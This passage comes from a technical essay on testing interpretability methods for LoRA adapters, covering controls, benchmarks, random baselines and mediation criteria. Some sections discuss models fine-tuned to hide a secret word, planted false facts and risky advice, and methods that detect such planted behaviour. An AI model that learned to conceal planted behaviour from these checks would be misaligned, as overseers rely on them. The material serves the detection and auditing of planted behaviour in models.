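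If a reliable reversal remains, the researcher should narrow the claim to what the readouts support. *From LoRA to Language* supports the claim that the MLP updates are sufficient for the *inventory* rule in this adapter, and that the attention updates are sufficient for most of the improvement in winning. It doesn't support an overall claim about where the adapter's "skill" is located.

*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* shows that three measures can agree partly because of an inadequate control. When the controls matched only LoRA-Norm's Frobenius norm, LoRA-Norm did better on the trained task, scored 1.23 points higher on other tasks (interval 0.56 to 1.91) and caused 0.77 points less forgetting. Once the controls had equal functional energy, the advantage on the trained task disappeared and the difference on other tasks fell to 0.32 points (interval −0.13 to 0.83). The reduction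 in forgetting shrank to 0.18 points (interval 0.04 to 0.35) but remained clear, so the better comparison supports only a small claim about forgetting.

### Readouts that should not move

If modules mediate only one behaviour, turning them off should leave other abilities intact. When a knockout stops a model from following a rule and halves its score on unrelated maths problems, general damage may explain both results. Researchers should therefore choose unrelated tasks in advance and use an equivalence test to check that scores on them hardly change.

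Winning the game can serve as one of these readouts for the *inventory* rule. Removing the MLP updates cut rule-following by 83 percentage points and the win rate by 13. If the two sets of 60 games are treated as independent, the interval for the drop in win rate is roughly 0 to 26 points. The removal affected rule-following far more than winning, but 60 games per set are too few to show that the ability to win was unaffected.

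Broad measures of text prediction can detect damage that leaves final answers unchanged, so they are useful alongside task scores. *Mechanist* uses perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after an intervention. *ScopeSAE* (2026) measures the ratio of perplexity after an intervention to perplexity before it, the change in entropy, and how often the most likely token stays the same.

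The unrelated tasks should include some that resemble the target in format. A knockout that stops a model from producing valid ALFWorld commands would eliminate the *inventory* rule while leaving multiple-choice scores intact. Testing the model on a different game with the same command format would reveal the problem. A task on which the base model and the adapted model both score close to zero would not help, because the score could hardly fall.

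## Testing the interpretability method itself

If the method that ranks modules is faulty, a search for important modules can identify the wrong ones even with matched controls, narrow intervals and consistent readouts. Resampling the prompts won't reveal the fault, because the fault affects every sample in the same way. Researchers therefore test methods on networks where they already know the answer, or where there is nothing to find.

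### Models with a known circuit

One way to test an interpretability method is to build a network around a chosen algorithm and check whether the method recovers it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles short programs into transformer weights, so its users know which attention heads and MLPs implement the program. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, so a method could do well just by finding the nonzero ones.

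Gupta and colleagues instead train transformers to follow a given circuit. They pair each step of a program with an attention head or MLP. During training, they replace one step's value with its value from a second input, make the matching swap in the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. Parts of the network with no counterpart in the program could still affect the output, so a second penalty discourages any change in the output when activations in those parts are swapped. Without that penalty, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output.

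Of the collection's 86 models, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, scored clearly higher than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two.

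ACDC did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients averaged over several steps. A non-significant difference across 16 models doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods are equally good on this benchmark, for the reasons given earlier about equivalence tests.

Even these circuits are established only for certain interventions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages or with values from other inputs, only components inside the circuit mattered, but when they set activations to zero, some components outside it mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zeroing is unreliable. One explanation is that training only required outside components to have no effect when their inputs changed. A component that adds the same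 constant for every input meets that requirement, but zeroing it removes the constant. Switching off an adapter module also removes any constant shift it adds, so a test adapter needs checking with the same kind of knockout that the method uses.

The models are also small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a worst case, arguing that any method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large models. This claim is too strong for gradient-based methods. The training left these models with unusually small gradients, which may be why plain attribution patching did badly.

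### Faithfulness and the true circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, combine a known-circuit test with tests on ordinary language models. On ordinary models nobody knows the true circuit, so they measure faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with activations outside the circuit replaced by those from another prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activations replaced in this way. For an adapter, the equivalent is $K(S)/T$, the keep-only effect as a share of the total effect.

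A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. If $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of them, the two summary scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from matching the full model, so its best value is 0. For the name-completion task, the table compares AUROC on a model whose circuit is known with CMD on two ordinary models.

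| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, activations from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients averaged along a path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
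| The same, with gradients averaged along a path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, a learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Faithfulness scores poorly predict which methods find the true circuit. Exact patching had the best (lowest) CMD on GPT-2 but the worst (lowest) AUROC on the known circuit, where it usually ranked true connections below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, but the resulting noise would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it. Information flow routes matched one of the best attribution methods on the known circuit, although the circuits this method found in ordinary models reproduced those models' behaviour badly.

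Results also differ between known-circuit tests. Plain attribution patching scored 0.73 to 0.78 on MIB's known-circuit model but did poorly on the InterpBench models, where a method based on interventions did best. Small differences between scores on the MIB model mean little, because it is the only known-circuit model in MIB and random scores averaged 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5.

CMD depends mainly on large circuits, because $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1. If a method's circuits recovered none of the behaviour with 5% of the connections and all of it with 10%, its CMD would still be about 0.075, which would look good in the table. In an adapter with 252 modules, 10% is 25 modules, so a good CMD wouldn't show that the method can pick out the few modules that matter.

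CPR has a different problem, which is that a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour can score higher than a circuit that matches the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight new circuit methods on MIB. The best CPR for name completion in GPT-2 was 2.43, whereas circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. The same method had a CMD of 0.03, which must describe different circuits because CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1.

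*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found a similar contrast between its own method and a rival, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, but its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for the paper's method. CMD is the better measure for a mediation claim because such a claim is about how the model produces its actual behaviour.

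The MIB leaderboard remains open, but the new methods in Arad and colleagues' comparison have no score on the known circuit. Their gains show a closer match to the models' outputs, not that they find the right components. *IBCircuit* (2026) grades its method against circuits from earlier papers, but Gupta and colleagues warn that nobody has shown such circuits to be the real ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight pairs of models and tasks to InterpBench, and uses known circuits to train a network that predicts circuits in models it hasn't seen. Neither InterpBench nor MIB tests methods on LoRA adapters.

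### Randomized networks

A researcher can also test a method by running it on a network that has learned nothing. In an early example, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers and examined the resulting saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. Some maps still looked plausible. A map that looks the same with or without learning can't show what the classifier learned.

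*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects more recent cases. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found apparently interpretable features. A sensible-looking label is therefore weak evidence, although the result doesn't show that all features from trained models are meaningless. Sparse-autoencoder features also did poorly in MIB's second set of tests, which involve locating a concept inside an activation vector. For example, a researcher runs a model on 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and replaces the supposed "carry" feature with its value from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the feature does represent the carry, the model should answer 32. In Llama-3.1, this worked in 38% of cases with sparse-autoencoder features and 47% with selected raw neurons, averaged over layers.

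*Dead Salmons* proposes comparing every finding with results from randomized versions of the same network, and tests the idea on probes. Each of its three experiments uses 100 randomized copies.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing or a majority baseline | Compared with randomized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review, from BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is distinguishable |
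| Part of speech, from BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are better, and by much less |
| Coordinates of a place, from Pythia-160m | About 100 standard deviations better | About 25 standard deviations better in the final layers |

Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe can still recover much of the information already in the words. In the third experiment, the researchers kept Pythia's trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers added something to this, but much of the apparent map of the world came from the place names themselves.

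Passing the comparison shows that a result depends on training, but not that the model uses the information, and failing it doesn't show that the information is absent. *Dead Salmons* calls removing such false findings a low bar. It also suggests narrower comparisons, such as randomizing one block, rotating the activations or using a partly trained checkpoint, each of which tests a different alternative explanation.

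The researcher should run the entire search on control adapters, which can either have random updates of matched size or be trained on shuffled labels. An untrained copy won't work as a control because its $B$ matrices are all zero, so knockouts have no effect and even a bad search would find nothing. Suppose knocking out the ten top-ranked modules lowers a score by 30 points. If the top ten in each of 20 control adapters, chosen by the same search, lower it by only 5 to 18 points, the original effect is larger than in any control. If several controls reach 30, the search can find ten modules whose removal does this much damage in almost any adapter. Because every control goes through the same selection, the comparison accounts for the exaggeration that comes from choosing the largest effects.

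### Explanations as statistical estimates

The larger proposal in *Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like a coefficient in a regression. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. For the oracle, the questions might be how much the probability of *leaf* changes when each group of modules is off, and the allowed explanations might be lists of at most ten modules. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is

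$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ is the size of the error. If the lowest error is still high, none of the allowed explanations is adequate. If several explanations share the lowest error, the evidence can't choose between them, and the researcher should report all of them.

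One objection the paper considers is that better methods will remove these failures without a new statistical framework. The paper responds that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted case by case. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm, so researchers should look for that. The paper argues that they would still need evidence that singles the algorithm out.

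Researchers using the framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the framework makes that choice visible. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses to test later.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

*Dead Salmons* gives a small example in which several circuits fit the evidence equally well. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves both $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, which are the same size and play identical roles.

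A different intervention, setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, rules out $\{B\}$. The network outputs 1, but $\{B\}$ treats $A$ as irrelevant and predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A,B\}$. Adding interventions can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

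The problem extends beyond such simple examples. A separate study by Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. *Dead Salmons* reports that many circuits remained after the search selected for both faithfulness and small size. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods for matching a network to a higher-level algorithm can also produce explanations for random networks. A high score for one explanation therefore doesn't rule out an incompatible one that scores just as well.

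With adapters, a researcher can search directly for another set of modules that accounts for the behaviour equally well. If keeping only ten modules on recovers 90% of the total adapter effect, the researcher can repeat the search with those ten excluded. If a second set also recovers 90%, each set is sufficient and neither is the only location of the behaviour. If the second search finds nothing comparable, the evidence for the first set is stronger, although the search may have missed a combination.

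### Patches that create the effect they report

Some methods look for a direction inside an activation vector. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces the vector's component along that direction in the first run with the component from the second. If the output changes to match the second prompt, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. Distributed alignment search, the best method overall in MIB's tests of concepts, trains the direction to make this replacement work as well as possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), cited in *Dead Salmons*, showed that this kind of replacement can succeed by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using.

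Suppose a vector has two entries, $(a, b)$, and the output is $y = c + 2b$, where $c$ comes from another part of the network. On the first prompt $a$ and $c$ are both −1, and on the second they are both 1. No other part of the network uses $a$, and $b$ is 0 on both prompts, so the model's answer depends entirely on $c$. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches values from the second prompt into the first.

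| What the researcher patches | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Entry $a$ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Entry $b$ | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The component along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two vectors have components of −0.707 and 0.707 along the diagonal direction. Replacing the first vector's component with the second's adds $1.414 \times (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1)$ to the first vector, which raises $b$ from 0 to 1 and changes the output from −1 to 1. The patch appears to succeed completely because this is exactly the output for the second prompt, but it has used a difference in $a$, which has no effect on the output, to change $b$, which affects the output but normally stays constant.

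Patching the whole vector leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the problem here. If patching along one direction has a much larger effect than replacing the whole vector, the researcher should suspect that the patch created the effect. The comparison doesn't prove this, since another part of the vector could really counteract that direction.

A direction that includes an unused entry isn't necessarily misleading. If $b$ in the example were also −1 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, the natural difference between the vectors would lie along the same diagonal. Half of its squared length would still come from the unused entry $a$, but the patch would restore a change in $b$ that really occurs. The researcher therefore needs to measure how much the part that affects the output varies in normal runs. That part is seldom perfectly constant in a trained network, so whether a direction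 is misleading is often a matter of degree.

An ordinary knockout avoids this kind of search because it only removes an update. The risk returns if a researcher trains a separate strength $\lambda$ for every module to maximise the behaviour, because the training could amplify a module that contributes almost nothing at its normal strength. Any modules found this way need a second test with each one either fully on or fully off.

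### Planting a behaviour in known modules

Adapters make it fairly easy to build a test with a known answer, because training can often place a behaviour in chosen modules. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a set of modules $S$. Train all the other modules on unrelated material, so that they contain real updates.
2. Freeze those updates, leave them on, and train only the modules in $S$ on the target behaviour.
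3. Switch off $S$ and check that the behaviour disappears. Then switch off everything else and check that it remains.
4. Run the method under test without telling it which modules are in $S$, and compare its list with the true one.

Without the unrelated training in the first step, any module outside $S$ would have an update of zero, and a method could find $S$ by looking for nonzero weights. The updates inside and outside $S$ should also have similar norms and energies. If the behaviour weakens in the third step when the other modules are off, $S$ has come to depend on them, so listing one of them would not clearly be a mistake. Randomly switching the other modules off while $S$ trains should reduce this dependence, for much the same reason as InterpBench's second penalty.

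Suppose the adapter has 252 modules, the behaviour is in 12 of them, and a method lists 20.

| | In the planted set | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| On the method's list | 9 | 11 |
| Not on the list | 3 | 229 |

The method found 9 of the 12 planted modules, a hit rate of 75%. It also flagged 11 of the 240 other modules, a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, so 11 of the 20 modules it flagged (55%) were wrong. Choosing 20 modules at random would find about one planted module on average, so the method is far better than chance but still unreliable about any single module. A fair evaluation would repeat this test with many planted adapters and resample by adapter rather than by module.

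To make some of the adapters harder to analyse, the researcher can plant the same behaviour in two separate sets of modules, either of which is enough to produce it, and test whether the method detects the redundancy. Other adapters should have no planted behaviour, so that any module the method reports is a false alarm. Even a perfect score would only show that the method works on behaviours like the planted ones. A behaviour that ordinary training has spread thinly over 100 modules may be much harder to find than one that a researcher has confined to 12.

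### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours may also be too easy to detect because researchers usually train them on narrow data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted properties, including false facts, risky financial advice and hinting at a secret word without saying it. The secret-word models, whose words include *leaf*, resemble the clue-giving models in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle experiment.

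The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Using only the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations while it wrote. The differences for a model trained on risky financial advice gave words such as *stocks* and *investments*, along with text related to *risk*. When the researchers added the difference for a model trained to love cats, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cats.

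An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. It did over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The agent had no access to the training data, so it learned a great deal about that data from the activations alone.

The paper attributes the traces to a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its training loss by favouring cake on every input. Removing the shift in activations made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data, which fits this account. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some cases it also made the model learn the intended property less well. The researchers can't rule out other artefacts.

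Fine-tuning on narrow data can leave a constant shift that appears on every prompt, and this could inflate a method's score in a test of planted modules. The shift adds to a module's functional energy, so a method might find the planted modules by detecting the shift rather than anything about the behaviour. The method would then do worse on an adapter that had learned the same behaviour from varied data. A better test would train one set of adapters on narrow data and another on mixed data, adjust the training until the behaviour is equally strong in both, and report hits and false alarms separately. If a method's hit rate falls sharply on the second set, its success on the first probably depended on the shift.

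### Update size and a known signal

Training a model to use a particular internal signal doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to make language models report one of their own internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron, so the location of the signal is known exactly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value during a run, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the value from clues in the text instead. The researchers call this causal bypass.

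They reduced the bypass by also changing the neuron's value at random during training and rewarding the model for reporting the changed value. A further penalty kept the model's ordinary predictions close to the original ones. They then plotted the Frobenius norm of the adapter's updates by layer. The norms peaked in the layer containing the neuron for MLP modules and one layer later for attention modules. This fits the architecture, because the next layer's attention is the first that can move the MLP's output to another position.

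Update norms were therefore a good guide to location in these models, whereas the evidence in the first section suggested that the size of an update reveals little about what a module does. The penalty on changes to ordinary predictions, which most fine-tuning lacks, may explain part of the difference because it discourages updates that the task doesn't need.

The plot is also only a partial test of norms as a method, because it averages over many adapters and doesn't count hits or false alarms for individual ones. It covers only the adapters with the special training, not those that bypassed the neuron. If norms also peak at the neuron's layer in the adapters that bypassed it, they would point to a signal that the model's report doesn't use.

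## How published adapter studies meet the criteria

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for mediation claims about adapters. Combining the requirements of several papers gives a joint rule with five conditions:

1. The intervention changes only the chosen modules and leaves the rest of the model working normally.
2. The confidence interval for the difference between the modules' effect and a matched control's effect excludes zero.
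3. The readouts named in advance all move in the same direction.
4. The researcher chose the modules on different data from the data used to measure their effects.
5. The method that found the modules has also worked on cases with a known answer.

In a study of activations, Eftekharizadeh required a matched control and separate data for selection and testing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using several readouts, and the known-answer tests come from benchmarks such as *InterpBench* and *MIB*. Those benchmarks contain no LoRA adapters, so for now a researcher has to plant a behaviour in an adapter and test the method on it. This matters less if the researcher had a reason to pick certain modules before the experiment, rather than searching for them.

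### Requiring every test to pass

Testing many modules separately makes false positives more likely, because any one of them can pass by chance. Requiring a single claim to pass several tests has the opposite effect, which statisticians call the intersection–union principle. Suppose one of the conditions is really false, for example because the module's effect is no larger than its control's. The researcher will accept the claim only if the test of that condition passes anyway, so

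$$P(\text{all tests pass}) \leq P(\text{the test of the false condition passes}) \leq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate of a single test, usually 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are correlated, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for their number. A module whose removal merely damages the model may pass on every readout, but it will pass the comparison with its control at most 5% of the time.

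Requiring every test to pass means missing some real effects. If a claim is true and three independent tests each have 80% power, all three pass only 51% of the time ($0.8^3 = 0.512$). With five such tests, the figure is 33%. For an 80% chance that all three pass, each test needs about 93% power, which takes roughly 50% more prompts. Tests on the same runs are usually positively correlated, which makes the loss of power smaller.

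The loss of power also depends on the criterion for the secondary readouts. A test with 80% power gives an estimate with the wrong sign only about 0.3% of the time, so requiring only the right sign from the secondary readouts loses almost no power if they are about as sensitive as the primary one. But signs can easily agree by chance, so protection against chance findings has to come mostly from the interval for the primary readout.

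The principle guards against false positives only if the researcher fixed the claim before running the tests. Someone who runs all the tests on 252 modules and reports whichever module passes has 252 chances of a false positive. The principle also assumes that each test has the error rate it is supposed to have. If an intervention damages the model and pushes every readout the same way, passing three tests may be no harder than passing one.

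### Three verdicts

A claim is *supported* if it meets all five conditions. It is *not established*, to use Eftekharizadeh's term, if it fails any condition or if any condition is untested. There is *evidence against* it if the whole interval for the difference from the control lies on the opposite side of zero from the predicted effect, or within a margin the researcher set in advance as negligible. A study's design can also rule out a claim directly, for instance if the adapter has no modules where they supposedly act.

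A failed test isn't evidence against a claim, and neither is a knockout effect reliably close to zero, since another component may perform the same function as the modules.

The verdicts apply to claims, and one paper can contain both a well-supported claim and a weak one.

### The blind spot in activation oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva's comparison of oracles is good evidence that the blind spot exists. Recovery of the secret word fell from 94% to 71% and 35%. When a language-model judge also accepted close associates, such as *foliage* for *leaf*, the figures were 99%, 86% and 51%.

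Their best control uses a single model that hides two words, *leaf* and *moon*, and all the oracles read the same activations from it. The table gives the average probability of each word over about 300 sets of activations from clue-giving prompts.

| Oracle trained on | Probability of *leaf* | Probability of *moon* |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| The *leaf* model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
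| The *moon* model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Compared with the oracle trained on the unmodified model, the *leaf* oracle gave *leaf* an 82% lower probability and *moon* a 25% lower one. The *moon* oracle gave *moon* a 55% lower probability and *leaf* a slightly higher one. A general loss of skill at reading activations would not produce this pattern. Each oracle's blind spot for its own word was weaker when the model it was trained on had been fine-tuned on data that was half ordinary conversation. In that case, the probability fell by 28% for *leaf* and 18% for *moon*.

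The claim that the updates in layers 18 to 23 mediate the blind spot has much less support. The knockout itself is clean, and it raised the probability of the secret word in all five oracles. But Bersia and Gaintseva report no matched control and no interval. They used one readout and one type of prompt, with 20 sets of activations for each word. They also chose the most effective range of layers using the same activations on which they measured its effect. All the oracles share one training seed.

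Twenty sets of activations may be too few to measure even the intact oracle. In this experiment, the intact *leaf* oracle, with all its modules on, gave *leaf* a probability of 0.143, and switching off layers 18 to 23 doubled that to about 0.29. In a separate analysis of confidence, the intact oracle gave *leaf* 0.28 on clue-giving prompts. The two figures for the intact oracle may come from different versions of the *leaf* model, or the 20 sets may be unrepresentative, but the difference between them is about as large as the effect of the knockout.

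Bersia and Gaintseva also examined depth by translating the oracle's activations into words at each layer and comparing the secret word's rank with its rank in the oracle trained on the unmodified model. The gap was small in early layers, appeared around the middle and grew sharply towards the end. However, switching off the updates in the last six layers raised the probability for only one word, and only by 7%. The two results are compatible if updates in the middle layers start the suppression and later layers amplify it. But the growing gap shows only where the suppression becomes visible in the activations, which may be well after the layers that cause it.

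The two-word model would allow a better test without further training. A researcher could switch off layers 18 to 23 in the *leaf* oracle and compare the changes in *leaf* and *moon*, preferably in logits because the starting probabilities are so different. Both readings would come from the same run, so the disturbance would be the same size. If *leaf* rose much more than *moon*, the updates would be suppressing that word specifically. If both rose equally, the updates would be suppressing secret words in general, or the knockout would have some broader effect. The mediation claim is not established until someone runs a test like this.

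### MLP blocks without adapters

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* attributes 58.4% of LoRA's measured effect to MLP blocks and 41.6% to attention blocks. The MLPs have no adapters, so the paper claims that they pass on changes that the attention modules made. The MLP share ranged only from 57.3% to 59.5% across datasets of Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. This stability, which the researchers find noteworthy, would also be expected if the share were a property of the base model.

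The paper reports the share for a model with no adapter only in an appendix. The table compares this share with results from a second experiment on adapted models, using 100 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | MLP share, no adapter | MLP share, rank 8 | MLP share, rank 16 | Rank-8 gap and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 58.1% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 4.3 points (2.6 to 6.1) |
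| Code | 60.0% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 3.8 points (2.4 to 5.2) |
| Dialogue | 56.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% | 6.3 points (4.6 to 8.0) |

Without an adapter, MLP blocks account for an average of 58.1% of the measured effect, almost the same as the headline figure of 58.4%. The headline figure therefore provides very little evidence about LoRA.

The second experiment is better suited to the question because it keeps what each block learned in pretraining. The researchers replaced each block's output in the adapted model with the output recorded with the adapter off. The MLP share was above 62% in every case, and all three intervals for its difference from the no-adapter figure exclude zero.

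These intervals don't provide the comparison with a control that the joint rule requires, because the two shares can't come from the same intervention. In a model with no adapter, replacing a block's output with an adapter-off recording changes nothing, so there would be no effect to divide between MLP and attention blocks. The no-adapter figure must come from another procedure, probably setting whole outputs to zero. The gap of about four to six points may reflect that difference in procedure rather than anything the adapter does.

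The shares are also not proportions of the total adapter effect. If a change made in layer 4 passes through the MLPs in layers 5 and 6, replacing either MLP's output may remove it, and the sum of the scores then counts it twice. The scores are absolute changes in the probability of one token, so changes in opposite directions add up when they should cancel.

The same problem affects the ranking of layers. The researchers ranked the base model's layers by setting block outputs to zero. Across five adapter configurations, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.89 with the ranking of layers by their contribution in the adapted model. The high correlation is useful for the researchers' purpose, which is to choose which layers to adapt before any training. But it is a reason for caution about mediation claims, because a layer can score highly for reasons unrelated to the adapter.

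The researchers also conclude that the important layers depend on the task. The top seven of 24 layers for different datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.395, where random choices would give about 0.17. The index ranged from 0.273 for three of the pairs to 0.75 for the Chinese and English instructions. But when they repeated a similar selection on the base model with different samples of 30 prompts from the same source, the index was only 0.653, so some of the disagreement between tasks is probably sampling variation.

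One experiment in the paper does switch off modules. In each attention layer, the researchers removed the update to one projection and kept the other two. Value updates accounted for 46% of the resulting changes, and query and key updates for about 27% each. Key and value updates have the same number of parameters, so capacity can't explain the difference between them. However, the value updates may simply be larger, which a norm-matched control would test.

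The replacement experiment supports the claim that MLP blocks pass on most of what the adapter changes, but doesn't establish it. The design rules out the stronger claim that LoRA stored what it learned in the MLP weights. The researchers don't make that claim, but a reader who saw only the phrase "MLP dominance" might assume it.

### A search that found no single location

*Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* starts from a mismatch between what an adapter was trained for and what it improved. In the clearest example, training on instructions raised a score for numerical answers from 0.133 to 0.632, but the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every constraint fell from 0.250 to 0.143. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. To measure the mismatch, the paper subtracts the gain on the intended task from the gain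 on the other task, which here gives 0.499 − (−0.107) = 0.606.

The mismatch recurs across repeated training runs. Over five seeds of one 8-billion-parameter model, the average difference was 0.511 with a standard deviation of 0.178, which gives an interval of about 0.29 to 0.73. The difference was also positive in most other settings, but it was −0.040 for one model with adapters only on its attention matrices.

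The numerical gain is harder to interpret. The score of 0.632 is the share of answers whose final number matches the reference. By exact match, which compares the whole answer, the instruction adapter and the base model both scored zero. The paper speculates that the adapter may have made the format of the answers more regular. The reported IFEval scores would fit a test set of 28 prompts, with 7 correct before training and 4 after, so the decline may amount to only three prompts.

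The paper looked for a cause in particular modules by comparing the instruction adapter's updates with those of an adapter trained on numerical problems, and by intervening on single modules and directions. It found only modest overlap and no strong causal evidence.

The paper treats the negative findings as evidence against a single-module explanation in one place and calls them inconclusive in another. Under the joint rule, they are inconclusive. Evidence against would require a preset margin and intervals inside it, and interventions on one module at a time can miss redundant pairs. The findings therefore don't establish either that a single module causes the mismatch or that the cause is spread across the network.

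### A few output directions in the last four layers

Training may use some output directions of a LoRA update more than others. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* that a small, late and structured part of the update accounts for most of an adapter's effect.

They first trained an ordinary adapter for a while. For each module, they then found a set of perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that spans the columns of $B$, and rewrote the matrix as

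$$B = UC, \qquad C = U^\top B.$$

The conversion leaves the update unchanged but makes each output direction a separate column of $U$ that a researcher can remove or keep. Sato and colleagues checked the conversion 14 times. Accuracy on held-out questions stayed the same each time, and the reconstructed matrices differed from the originals by at most 0.25% in relative Frobenius norm. This is good evidence that the conversion doesn't disturb the model. They then froze $U$ and continued training the rest.

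The study's conclusion about late layers depends heavily on its design. It trained adapters only on the query, output and down projections of the last four layers, in two 3-billion-parameter models. The directions with the largest effects were in late modules of these types, but the adapters had no other modules. The result may be evidence of differences among those 12 modules, but it can't show that late layers matter more than early or middle ones.

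Three experiments offer evidence on whether the useful part of an adapter is small. In one, Sato and colleagues kept only the top few directions in each module and continued training. Across three maths benchmarks, two models and two seeds, the best result always came from keeping two or four directions. But because training continued after the cut, this shows how well a few directions can be trained to do the task, not how much the finished adapter depended on them. Keeping fewer directions may also have helped by limiting overfitting, since there were only 1,024 training examples.

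Another experiment involved no further training. Sato and colleagues replaced each $B$ with its projection onto a chosen set of directions, which keeps only the part of the update that lies along them. Projection onto the learned directions preserved almost all of the adapter's performance on GSM8K, and projection onto random directions lost it. The size of the update explains why this is a weak comparison. If $U$ contains $k$ random directions in an output of $d$ dimensions, then on average

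$$\mathbb{E}\,\|UU^\top B\|_F^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\|B\|_F^2.$$

A random projection onto 16 of 2,048 directions keeps, on average, 0.8% of the update's squared norm. This is close to a complete knockout, so the loss of performance shows mainly that the adapter had some effect. A norm-matched control would multiply the projected update by $\sqrt{2048/16} \approx 11.3$. The scaled update would have the same size as the original on average and respond to the same inputs, but write to different directions.

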